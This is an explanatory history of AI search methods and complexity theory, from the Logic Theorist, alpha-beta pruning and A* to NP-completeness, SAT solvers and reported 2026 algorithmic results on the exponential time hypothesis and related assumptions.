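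A machine can search for a proof systematically by deriving everything that follows from the axioms in one step, then everything that follows in two, and so on until it reaches the theorem. This method will eventually find any proof that exists, but the number of formulas multiplies at every step, so it usually takes too long to be practical. The Logic Theorist instead worked backwards from the theorem. To prove B, it looked among the axioms and earlier theorems for one of the form "A implies B", then tried to prove A. It also skipped any that didn't look similar enough to the formula it was trying to prove. This sometimes ruled out a usable step, but it made many searches short enough to finish. Such a rule of thumb is called a heuristic, and heuristic search uses one to decide which of many candidates to try.

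According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and one of its proofs was more elegant than theirs. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a short article that listed the program as an author.

Logicians didn't need these proofs, which had been in print since 1910. Newell, Shaw and Simon explained in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) that they wanted to learn how anyone manages to solve difficult problems. An earlier report, *The Logic Theory Machine*, describes the program as one of a variety of systems to be built "for empirical study". The Logic Theorist still counts as engineering in Harris's sense, because it had a particular job and could fail at it. But its builders were already looking for general principles, so the insights that followed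 weren't simply by-products of practical work.

In their next program, the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon tried to separate the method of solving problems from the subject matter. The program, described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), used means-ends analysis, which compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that reduces it. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal. For example, to solve 7x + 2 = 3x + 10, the goal is an equation of the form "x = a number". The 3x on the right is one difference from that form, and subtracting 3x from both sides gives 4x + 2 = 10. The 2 on the left is another, and subtracting it gives 4x = 8. The last difference is the 4 multiplying x, and dividing by it gives x = 2. Newell and Simon got many of the program's mechanisms from transcripts of people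 thinking aloud as they worked on problems.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, started programming a computer to play checkers in the early 1950s and kept returning to it for about twenty years. His program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces on each side. It could improve the weights by itself. When looking ahead gave a position a different score from the formula's direct score, the program adjusted the formula to bring the two closer. It also stored positions it had encountered with their scores, and reusing those scores in effect let it search further ahead the next time.

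The program soon began beating Samuel. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) notes that he was interested in how people play games and in learning itself, so he too was doing research through a working system. He had no theory showing that his adjustments would lead to good play. His program learned from the difference between successive predictions decades before researchers developed that idea into a substantial theory.

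### Alpha-beta pruning

In games like checkers and chess, a program has to allow for an opponent who will choose the reply that hurts it most. It can do this with minimax, which Shannon introduced to computer chess, as *The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence* recounts. The program scores the positions at the end of its look-ahead, called leaves, and works back, assuming that the opponent will pick the lowest score on its turns and the program will pick the highest on its own.

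If the program has three possible moves, each with three possible replies, the search tree has nine leaves. Minimax examines all nine, though it often doesn't need to.

| Program's move | Scores after the opponent's replies | What the move is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 8, 6 | 5 |
| B | 3, skipped, skipped | at most 3 |
| C | 4, skipped, skipped | at most 4 |

Move A is worth 5, because the opponent would choose the reply that leaves 5. The first reply to B leaves 3. The other replies might lower B's value but can't raise it, so B can't beat A and the program can skip those replies. The same reasoning rules out C after one reply. The program has examined only five leaves, but its choice is certain to be the one minimax would have made. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two limits it updates as it searches. Alpha is the highest score the program can already guarantee itself,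 and beta is the lowest score the opponent can already hold it to.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it looks at its own moves from worst to best, and at the opponent's weakest replies first, it examines all nine leaves.

In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore published an analysis of how much the method can save. With 10 moves in every position and a look-ahead of 6 moves, three by each side, there are a million (10⁶) leaves. To show that the position is worth at least some value v, the program needs one good move at each of its own turns but must consider all 10 replies at each of the opponent's, which takes 1,000 (10³) leaves. To show that the position is worth no more than v, it must consider all 10 of its own moves but only one good reply to each, which takes another 1,000. One leaf belongs to both groups, so the best case is 1,999 leaves. In general,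 the best case is roughly the square root of the full number, so a program can look about twice as far ahead for the same work. For 40 moves per position, which is closer to chess, and a look-ahead of 8 moves, the Chessprogramming wiki gives about 5.1 million leaves instead of 6.6 trillion.

Several people invented the method independently. McCarthy suggested it at the Dartmouth conference in 1956, after Alex Bernstein described his plans for a chess program, but Bernstein wasn't convinced. Newell, Shaw and Simon used a related form of pruning in their 1958 chess program. Samuel later said that his checkers program had used the method, though he hadn't thought it important enough to describe. Alexander Brudno developed it in the Soviet Union, and Reinefeld lists Brudno's 1963 article as the first published paper on it.

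Most of these people had game programs or were advising someone who did, whereas Turing and Church reached their common result without any machine. This supports Harris. The programs were all too slow in the same way, so everyone had reason to notice the same waste. Brudno may be an exception, since McCarthy recalled his description as entirely abstract.

McCarthy didn't at first realise that plain alpha-beta always gives the same answer as full minimax. His own version used optimistic and pessimistic estimates of each position. Daniel Edwards and Timothy Hart, who worked with him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), established the equivalence in 1961, about five years after he found the method. This small theorem had a large practical benefit, because everyone could then use alpha-beta without worrying about missing a good move.

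### Route planning for Shakey

A group at the Stanford Research Institute worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot, from 1966 to 1972. Shakey had to cross rooms with large blocks in the way. Its programmers chose waypoints near the corners of the blocks and calculated which pairs a straight, unobstructed path could connect. The robot's problem then became finding the shortest route through a network of points.

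Mathematicians already had methods that were certain to find the shortest route, but these searched outward from the start in every direction and wasted time on points that led away from the goal. AI researchers had faster methods that did not guarantee the shortest route. *Experiments with the Graph Traverser program* (Doran and Michie, 1966) described a program that scored each state of a puzzle by how far it seemed to be from the goal and continued from the one that seemed closest. Nils Nilsson, a member of the Shakey group who knew of this work, suggested scoring each waypoint by its straight-line distance from the goal. Bertram Raphael suggested adding the distance the robot would have travelled to reach the waypoint. After staring at a wall at home for over an hour, Peter Hart concluded that using this sum would always lead to a shortest route as long as the estimate of the remaining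 distance was never too high.

They called the method A* and published it as Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. It gives each point n the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. The program repeatedly takes the point with the lowest score and looks at its neighbours, and it stops when the goal itself has the lowest score.

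Suppose two roads leave a town. One runs 2 km to A, which is 6 km from the goal in a straight line. The other runs 7 km to B, which is 4 km from the goal in a straight line. A program that used only the remaining distance would go to B and might reach the goal after 11 km. A* gives A a score of 2 + 6 = 8 and B a score of 7 + 4 = 11, so it explores A first. If the road from A to the goal is 7 km long, the whole route is 9 km. The program can then stop without exploring B, because no route through B can be shorter than 11 km.

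The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose the program is about to stop with a route that isn't the shortest. It can't have finished exploring the shortest route, so that route contains a point that the program has already found the best way to reach but has not yet explored. For this point, g is correct and h is no more than the true remaining distance, so f is no more than the length of the shortest route, and therefore less than the length of the route the program is about to accept. But the program always takes the lowest f first, so it would have explored this point instead of stopping.

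If the estimate can be too high, the proof fails. With an estimate of 12 km for A, A's score would be 14, and the program would go through B and accept the 11 km route. If the estimate is always zero, the guarantee holds but the program searches in all directions. The closer the estimate is to the true distance without exceeding it, the fewer points the program generally examines. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also proved that, under a mild assumption, no method with the same guarantee examines fewer points unless it has better information.

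They had engineering in mind from the first page, where they complained that no theory existed for comparing the ad hoc search strategies people had proposed, such as Samuel's program and Herbert Gelernter's geometry prover. Nilsson's and Hart's recollections come from decades later, but only two years after the method appeared, Pohl (1970) traced it to the need to guide the robot. In *Shakey*, Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) write that researchers across the field also had workable ideas about heuristic search before they had proofs.

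Leading journals rejected the paper. Hart suspects that the editors sent it to mathematicians, who had little interest in theorems about finite networks and saw no real difference between a network of ten points and one of ten trillion. The difference matters a great deal to anyone waiting for a program to finish, so experience with slow programs probably helped people both find the result and recognise its importance.

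Few results from the 1960s have been used as widely as A*. Programmers use it to move characters around in computer games and to analyse sentences. One of Nilsson's former students told Axios that the work motivated everything in Waze and Google Maps (*Remembering an AI pioneer*, 2019). That gives A* too much credit, since road-navigation software also depends on a lot of calculation done in advance.

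### Programs as experiments

Newell and Simon drew a philosophy from this kind of history. In 1975 they received the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, and their lecture was published the following year as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They argued that every new program is an experiment in which its builders pose a question to nature and get clues to the answer by watching the program run. Builders can learn many lessons from one program because they can inspect it to see why it failed. A single copy of a theorem prover is enough to show that it failed because there were too many possibilities to search.

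Newell and Simon said the knowledge gained this way is mostly qualitative, like the germ theory of disease, which tells doctors what kind of cause to look for without identifying the germ. They proposed two qualitative laws for AI. The physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a machine that can store, combine and interpret symbols has what general intelligence requires, and that anything with general intelligence is such a machine. The heuristic search hypothesis holds that these machines solve problems by generating candidates and changing them step by step until one works. A good problem-solver uses what it knows about the problem to avoid most of the search.

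This was the strongest early statement of a view like Harris's. Newell and Simon listed the steps that led to their idea of a symbol system and said that only Turing's was "theoretically motivated", while the others had "deep empirical roots". They traced the stored program to experience with ENIAC, and list processing (which lets symbols in memory point to other symbols) to attempts to write intelligent programs. They noted that the Logic Theorist already contained the beginnings of best-first search, the family of methods that includes A*, though nobody had named it. People reinvented the main search techniques several times, and general discussions of them were hard to find before the middle or late 1960s.

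They were not neutral, since they took most of their examples from their own research. But the histories of alpha-beta and A* support their account of the order of events, and they acknowledged Turing as the obvious exception.

A more serious weakness is that generalisations from working systems can become outdated as computers improve. Newell and Simon said that experience had made brute-force search look much less promising for chess, and they called this one of the important empirical findings of the research. In 1997 a computer that relied mainly on very fast search beat the world chess champion. Checkers had followed a similar course. By 1994 a program called Chinook was looking at least 19 moves ahead and had a table of the correct result for each of the 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces. In 2007 its developers finished proving that perfect play by both sides ends in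 a draw. Newell and Simon's finding depended as much on the machines of their time as on chess itself, whereas Knuth and Moore's count of leaves holds however fast the machine is.

### The demand for theory first

Other researchers wanted to start from principles. The American Scientist article describes an early split between "neats", who relied on deductive logic, and "scruffies", who also accepted analogy and reasoning from examples. McCarthy was a neat, although he had contributed to alpha-beta search. He wanted people to write the knowledge a machine needed as statements in logic, from which the machine would deduce what to do.

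Shakey's builders tried this with a program called QA3. It worked for very short plans, but the programmers had to state both what each action changed and what it left unchanged. Pushing one box doesn't move the others, and QA3 had to deduce this for every box. Plans of more than two or three steps exhausted the computer's memory. Nilsson and Richard Fikes then adopted the convention that everything stays the same except what an action's description lists as changed. They combined this with means-ends analysis from the General Problem Solver, and the resulting planner, STRIPS, could produce plans of about six actions in two minutes. Many later planners kept its way of describing actions.

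This is a good example of what Harris called a failed system outlining the issue. It also shows that the theory still had some use, because STRIPS described Shakey's world in logic and used theorem proving. Newell and Simon gave a clearer example of theory getting in the way. Some researchers on automatic theorem proving resisted heuristics because they couldn't prove that a program using them would find every proof. Their programs kept running into too many possibilities to search until the researchers accepted heuristics.

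David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, made the most careful case for theory in *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View* (1977). He wanted researchers to settle what a machine should compute, and why, before asking how. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. Its theory is the same whether someone computes it with a fast serial algorithm or with lenses and light. When what is computed can be separated from how it is computed, the problem has what Marr called a Type 1 theory, which only has to be worked out once.

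But Marr allowed that some problems have no clean theory. When many processes act at once, the simplest explanation may be a description of how they interact, which he called a Type 2 theory. He suggested protein folding as a candidate, since many forces pull on the chain and ignoring any of them could give the wrong shape. He wrote that most AI programs so far amounted to Type 2 theories, and the danger was that a clean theory might exist but be hard to see among the many small decisions that go into a large program. He considered a program without a clean theory interesting only if it worked, and most of them worked badly.

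Marr disagreed with Newell and Simon most about what to study. He criticised their later work on production systems, which are programs made of many "if this, then do that" rules, because it studied a mechanism instead of a problem. He thought such programs could imitate human performance without explaining it. A* is a useful test of this criticism because it fits Marr's description of a Type 1 result very well, with an exact problem, a proof, and no dependence on any machine, yet it grew out of practical work on a particular robot and an earlier puzzle-solving program.

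Marr wouldn't have been very surprised. He called exploratory programs an essential part of the field's development, and said that most of what they had taught was negative: the first twenty obvious ideas about intelligence were too simple or wrong. This is close to Harris's claim about failures. Marr differed mainly in thinking that the field had explored for long enough and that researchers should now pick problems likely to have clean solutions.

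Later events partly supported Marr's doubts about protein folding. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a large neural network that learned from known structures and related protein sequences, predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods. Nobody has reduced the network to a short theory. But Marr had expected progress from detailed simulation of the physical forces, and AlphaFold mostly replaced that simulation with learning from data.

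### Search by populations

Evolutionary methods, the last item on Harris's list, are also a form of search, carried out by a population of candidates. Several groups tried them independently in the 1960s. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, engineering students in Berlin, wanted to reduce air drag on objects. They changed the angles of a hinged plate at random in a wind tunnel and kept the changes that reduced drag. Their first experiments used a single candidate and one altered copy at a time, and larger populations came later.

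John Holland, at the University of Michigan, came to the idea through biology, particularly a book on natural selection by R. A. Fisher, the statistician who developed maximum likelihood. Holland's genetic algorithm represents each candidate as a string of digits. To make a new candidate, it cuts two good strings at the same random place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. His 1975 book offered a theory of why such methods should work. The theory uses schemas, which are patterns that many strings share, such as "1 in the first place and 0 in the second, with anything elsewhere".

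Holland's schema theorem gives a minimum for the number of strings that will have a given pattern in the next generation. Leaving out random changes to single digits, it is

expected number next time ≥ m × (f / F) × (1 − p × d / (L − 1))

Here m is the number of strings that now have the pattern, f is their average score, F is the average score of the whole population, p is the chance that a string gets cut and joined, d is the distance between the outermost fixed digits, and L is the length of the string. Suppose ten strings of 11 digits share a pattern, score 20 percent above average, and each have a 70 percent chance of being cut. If the fixed digits are next to each other, only one of the ten possible cuts separates them, and the theorem's lower bound is 10 × 1.2 × 0.93, or about 11 strings. If they are at opposite ends, every cut separates them, and the bound falls to about 4. Holland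 concluded that short, good patterns multiply and that the algorithm then assembles them into good solutions.

The inequality is correct, but it is not enough to support the conclusion. It covers only one generation. The averages change as the population changes, so a pattern that is 20 percent above average in one generation may not be in the next, and one can't apply the same growth rate repeatedly. The inequality also does not establish that combining good pieces produces a good whole.

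In the early 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed a test that should have suited the genetic algorithm. Each string had 64 digits in eight blocks and earned points for every block that was all ones. The genetic algorithm needed about 61,000 trials on average to complete all eight blocks. A much simpler program, which changed one digit at random and kept the result unless it was worse, needed about 6,200. As a string with one complete block spread through the population, its wrong digits in other blocks spread too, and the population lost the variety it needed to complete those blocks. Holland's theory had led him to expect the opposite result, so it can't have been a good guide to when the method works.

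In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a broader limit, the no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, all search methods that never repeat a trial do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose three boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, and a method opens the first box and finds a 1. Four of the eight possible arrangements remain. The second box holds a 1 in two of them, and so does the third, so no rule for choosing the next box is better than any other. Newell and Simon had made the same point informally in their lecture, saying that no searcher can show more intelligence than another if solutions lie at random.

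The theorem rules out evolution as the best method for problems in general. It doesn't make search pointless, because real problems aren't a random sample from all possible problems, most of which have no pattern. A method does well by using some regularity in the problem, and random changes to a string use very little.

For many years evolutionary methods were most useful where people could score a design but had little idea how to improve it. In 2006 a NASA mission carried antennas that an evolutionary program had designed, which looked like bent paper clips. Computer programs were harder to evolve because most random changes to working code break it.

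Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) got around this by having large language models make the changes. The user supplies a program and a way of scoring it. AlphaEvolve repeatedly picks some of the better programs from a growing collection, prompts a model to improve on them, then runs the new program and stores it with its score. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method that also extends to larger matrices, known since 1969, needs 49. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Later in 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which produced a record-setting arrangement of circles in a square after only about 150 trial programs.

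The language model does much of what Newell and Simon recommended, because it mainly proposes changes that look promising. DeepMind's tests suggest that the population matters too. Results on two mathematical problems got worse when the system started from the same initial program every time instead of building on its earlier successes, and also when it used only a smaller language model.

In 2008 evolutionary methods were probably the weakest item on Harris's list. The idea came from Darwin, and engineers such as Rechenberg applied it without needing to learn it from failed machines. Its best-known theory had given people little help in deciding when to use it, and Harris's fourth item, search and optimization, already covered the useful part. AlphaEvolve makes the choice look better now, but evolutionary methods became much more powerful once something else could supply good variations.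 Heuristic search has a far stronger claim to its place on the list, because it changed more and its origins match Harris's account more closely.

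## 1965 to 2026: Complexity theory and the limits of efficient programs

### The combinatorial explosion

In the early 1970s Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, needed help deciding which AI projects to fund, and he asked James Lighthill for a report. McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* describes Lighthill as a famous hydrodynamicist who claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey, with comments from four other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

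One of Lighthill's central criticisms was that programs that could solve toy problems failed on larger ones because of a "combinatorial explosion". The Wikipedia article *Lighthill report* summarises his argument that general methods soon took impractically long, and that only detailed rules of thumb for the particular problem could make them workable. Chess programs still played like amateurs, and Lighthill found the work on robots with hands and eyes entirely disappointing. He expected researchers to abandon this part of AI within 25 years. They didn't, but British funding shrank for about a decade.

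Suppose a problem involves n yes-or-no choices and a program tries every combination, which takes 2ⁿ steps. A cleverer program for another problem takes n³ steps. Both run on a machine that does a billion steps a second.

| Choices (n) | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 64 microseconds | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
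| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster lets the n³ program handle ten times as many choices in the same time. The other program can handle only ten more choices, so faster hardware hardly helps it.

The table doesn't show whether a fast program could replace the slow one. Complexity theory, Harris's third item, is an attempt to answer that question. He described it on Overcoming Bias as "intractability proofs for various flavors of reasoning and search".

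### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theorists sort problems by how the necessary time or memory grows with n, the length of the input. They use four main classes of yes-or-no questions:

- P contains the questions that some program answers in at most a fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³. Theorists call this polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take much longer.
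- PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the questions that a program can answer in 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.

Each class contains the one before it. A program can try every possible proof in turn, reusing the same memory, so NP lies inside PSPACE. A program with s bits of memory has only 2ˢ possible memory contents and loops forever if it returns to an earlier state, so PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME.

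In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version of the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that machines can solve more problems when given enough extra time. The proof resembles the halting argument with a time limit added. Imagine a program called Clock that takes the text of another program, n characters long, and runs that program on its own text for up to 2ⁿ steps. If the program answers "yes" in that time, Clock answers "no". Otherwise, Clock answers "yes".

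Suppose a program always gave the same answers as Clock in only n³ steps. Someone could pad its text with useless comments until 2ⁿ was far larger than n³. Clock would then run the padded program to the end and give the opposite answer, contradicting the assumption that the two always agree. The same argument works for any other polynomial, so Clock's question is outside P, although Clock answers it in roughly exponential time.

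The time hierarchy theorem implies that P and EXPTIME differ. At least one of the steps from P to NP, NP to PSPACE, and PSPACE to EXPTIME must therefore add problems, but nobody has proved which.

Some of the outright proofs concern games that AI researchers had worked on. In the early 1980s theorists proved that perfect play in chess and checkers takes exponential time on n-by-n boards. Chinook's developers could still solve ordinary checkers, because the theorem is about how the required time grows with the size of the board, and their board was fixed at 64 squares.

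### How one problem can stand for thousands

Most of the problems that troubled AI programs are in NP or just above it, which the outright proofs don't cover, so theorists compare these problems using reductions. A reduction is a fast procedure that translates every case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast program for B can be used to solve A quickly.

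In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, the question of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. His construction starts from the program that checks proofs for the problem. The checker's run can be written as a table in which each row shows the whole of its memory at one step. Cook gave every entry its own variables, then wrote conditions requiring each row to follow from the one above by the machine's rules and the last row to contain the answer "yes". Each condition involves only a few entries, so the formula combining them isn't too long. It can be satisfied exactly when there is a proof that the checker would accept.

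A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems in scheduling, packing, routing and similar subjects are NP-complete. One of them is the clique problem. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

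The reduction to cliques starts from 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which the formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z" and each clause must have at least one true entry. For example, a formula might have 300 clauses.

1. Create one person for every entry of every clause, which makes 900 people.
2. Make two people friends if they come from different clauses and don't contradict each other, as "x" and "not x" would.
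3. If some values satisfy the formula, pick one true entry from each clause. These 300 people come from different clauses and can't contradict one another, so they form a clique.
4. If there is a clique of 300, it must have one person from every clause, because people from the same clause are never friends. No two of them contradict each other, so all 300 entries can be true at once, and the formula is satisfiable.

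A fast algorithm for finding cliques would therefore also give fast algorithms for 3-SAT and, by Cook's theorem, for every other problem in NP. Either all NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, in which case P = NP, or none do.

### How much of this came from slow programs

Karp is the best example in support of Harris's view. He joined IBM in 1959, where he worked on getting computers to design switching circuits and, with Michael Held, on the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. There are about 60 million billion possible tours of 20 cities. The method Held and Karp published in 1962 finds the shortest in roughly 400 million steps, but the work still more than doubles with each extra city. Karp had worked on such problems for a decade when he read Cook's paper, and he knew which ones mattered to people who needed to run programs.

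Jack Edmonds is a weaker example. At the US National Bureau of Standards, he studied how to pair off as many people as possible when only some pairs are compatible. Many mathematicians considered such finite problems trivial because they could be solved by trying every pairing. In 1965 Edmonds proposed calling an algorithm "good" if its number of steps grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, and he gave one for pairing. His colleagues applied mathematics to practical planning, which probably helped him see why the distinction mattered, but he found the algorithm through graph theory rather than by studying failed programs.

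Cook was connected to AI's early programs through his doctoral supervisor, Hao Wang, whose theorem provers of the late 1950s had proved hundreds of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. Cook called his own paper *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov in the Soviet Union, reached much the same result without knowing of Cook's and published it in 1973. Soviet mathematicians had been arguing since the 1950s about *perebor*, or brute-force search, especially whether it was the only way to find the smallest circuit for a given job. In *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, Trakhtenbrot recalls that these disputes influenced both the theory and the people who developed it. So the American programs can't have been essential to the result, though circuit design is also an engineering problem.

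Logic alone could also lead to the question. In 1956 Gödel wrote to von Neumann asking how fast a machine could find a proof of length n. He pointed out that if about n or n² steps were enough, machines could take over mathematicians' reasoning about yes-or-no questions. No slow theorem prover had prompted his letter. Hartmanis and Stearns worked at General Electric, but they based their theorem on Turing's machines rather than the company's programs.

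Gödel's letter had no known influence on the subject, and few people heard of it until the 1980s. Karp's list had an immediate effect because so many people had already failed to solve the problems on it. So engineering experience probably contributed more to the theory's importance than to its development. Similarly, in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), Fortnow partly credits the slow machines he programmed as a student for his understanding of computing's limits, but adds that many colleagues came from mathematics and did fine without that experience.

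### Planning, probability and neural networks

Three results from around 1990 dealt directly with methods that AI researchers were using. One of these, by Tom Bylander, concerned STRIPS planners, which describe each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Only very severe restrictions on the actions make the problem easier.

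One reason is that the shortest plan can be extremely long. Suppose there are 30 switches, all off. A switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and turning it on turns those switches off. Turning on all 30 amounts to counting in binary and takes 1,073,741,823 actions, so the plan is far too long to serve as a quickly checkable proof.

Bylander's analysis also helped people build planners, because it identified easier cases. If actions only add facts and never remove any, a program can quickly determine whether a plan exists. Planners of the late 1990s and early 2000s, such as Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel's FF, ignored the facts that actions remove, solved this simplified problem, and used the length of the resulting plan to estimate the distance to the goal. This is again heuristic search, but the program computes the estimate without a person having to design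 it for each problem.

In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Bayesian networks are diagrams of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each point. A medical network, for example, might give the probability of a cough for each combination of diseases. The calculation is hard because a network can encode a logical formula. Each variable becomes a fair coin flip, each clause becomes a point that is true when the clause is, and a final point is true when all the clauses are. The final point has a probability above zero of being true exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

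Cooper concluded that researchers should stop looking for an efficient general method and work on special cases and approximations. Many did, and in this case the negative result led to useful research. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating the probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard, but it would have been a mistake to stop working on approximations because of that. In the same year, Berrou's team published its error-correcting codes, whose decoder worked very well. Other researchers later recognised the decoder as a method for approximate inference in a Bayesian network with loops, where nobody had a general guarantee that it would work.

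Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with only three units has any weights that give the right answer on every training example. Two of the units read the inputs and the third combines their outputs. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The proof changed little about how people trained neural networks, although taken at face value it suggested that training one with billions of weights would be impractical.

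The theorem is about finding a perfect fit with a fixed, very small network on the worst possible set of examples. Blum and Rivest stressed the importance of choosing a suitable network for the problem, and they left open the case of units with smooth outputs. People who train large networks use far more weights than a minimal solution would need, choose units that suit gradient descent, and accept a low loss instead of a perfect fit. A bigger network need not be harder to train than a three-unit one, because extra units create many more acceptable solutions.

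### Solvers for problems without a fast algorithm

Satisfiability is an example of a hard problem that people solve every day. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996 while working on the design and testing of computer chips. The solver picks a value for one variable and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies which choices were responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

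For example, suppose the formula contains "not a or b", "not a or c" and "not b or not c". If the solver guesses that a is true, b and c must both be true, which violates the third clause, so the solver learns the clause "not a". A simple backtracking program that had already guessed 30 unrelated variables might rediscover the same contradiction for every combination of their values, up to about a billion times, while the learned clause prevents the solver from repeating it.

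Chip makers use such solvers on formulas with millions of variables. This doesn't contradict Cook's theorem, because the theorem covers all formulas, and those that describe real chips have a great deal of structure. Some small formulas are still too hard for the solvers. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the kind of reasoning they rely on needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons can't each have one of n holes to themselves. A child can see that this is impossible, but a standard solver can't get through the proof for even a few dozen pigeons.

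A well-known 1979 textbook by Michael Garey and David Johnson had a cartoon of an employee who can't find a fast algorithm but can tell his boss that a crowd of famous people can't either. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow says the cartoon implied that people should give up once a problem turned out to be NP-complete, whereas he now treats NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches. Solvers already handle many practical cases of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem. Harris's engineers did run into a limit, but many of them could have worked around it, and an insight that only revealed the limit could have led them to stop trying.

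### Assumptions that failed in October 2026

Many hardness results rest on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. One was the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c > 0. Fortnow judged in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove such assumptions soon, including a stronger form of this one. OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows as n × log log n / √(log n), slightly slower than n.

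The improvement is real but has no practical use. If the formula's logarithms are base 2 and its unknown constant is 1, the exponent for a million variables is about 0.97n, much worse than the roughly 0.39n of older methods. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat clause-learning solvers. He explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem either, because the reduction to 3-SAT creates too many variables. The obvious translation needs a variable for every pairing of a city with a place in the tour, or n² variables for n cities, and an exponent slightly below n² is still far larger than n.

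Anthropic disproved two other assumptions in the same month, as Gasarch describes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). People had believed that checking whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero takes essentially n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points takes n³. Anthropic found algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the first algorithm saves less than 2 percent of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

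These cases matter for Harris's thesis because the main evidence for all three assumptions was the accumulated failure of many clever people to find faster algorithms. The new algorithms are barely faster, so the limit those failures suggested was only slightly wrong. Gasarch had written two years earlier that he had a better reason for believing P ≠ NP, since a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. He had wished for a similar theorem behind the other assumptions.

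### The permanent and the determinant

The largest advance towards a proof that P ≠ NP came the following month and concerned arithmetic. The determinant and the permanent are numbers calculated from a square matrix, which is a table of numbers with as many rows as columns. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n matrix, the permanent is the sum of all the products that take one number from each row and each column. The determinant uses the same products, but half of them are subtracted.

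A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 billion billion such products. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that a program can calculate the determinant in a few thousand operations, by subtracting multiples of one row from another. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the best known methods take about 2ⁿ steps for an n-by-n table. If each row is a worker and each column is a job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 where they can't, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job that they can do. Counting these assignments seems to be hard, even though finding one is easy.

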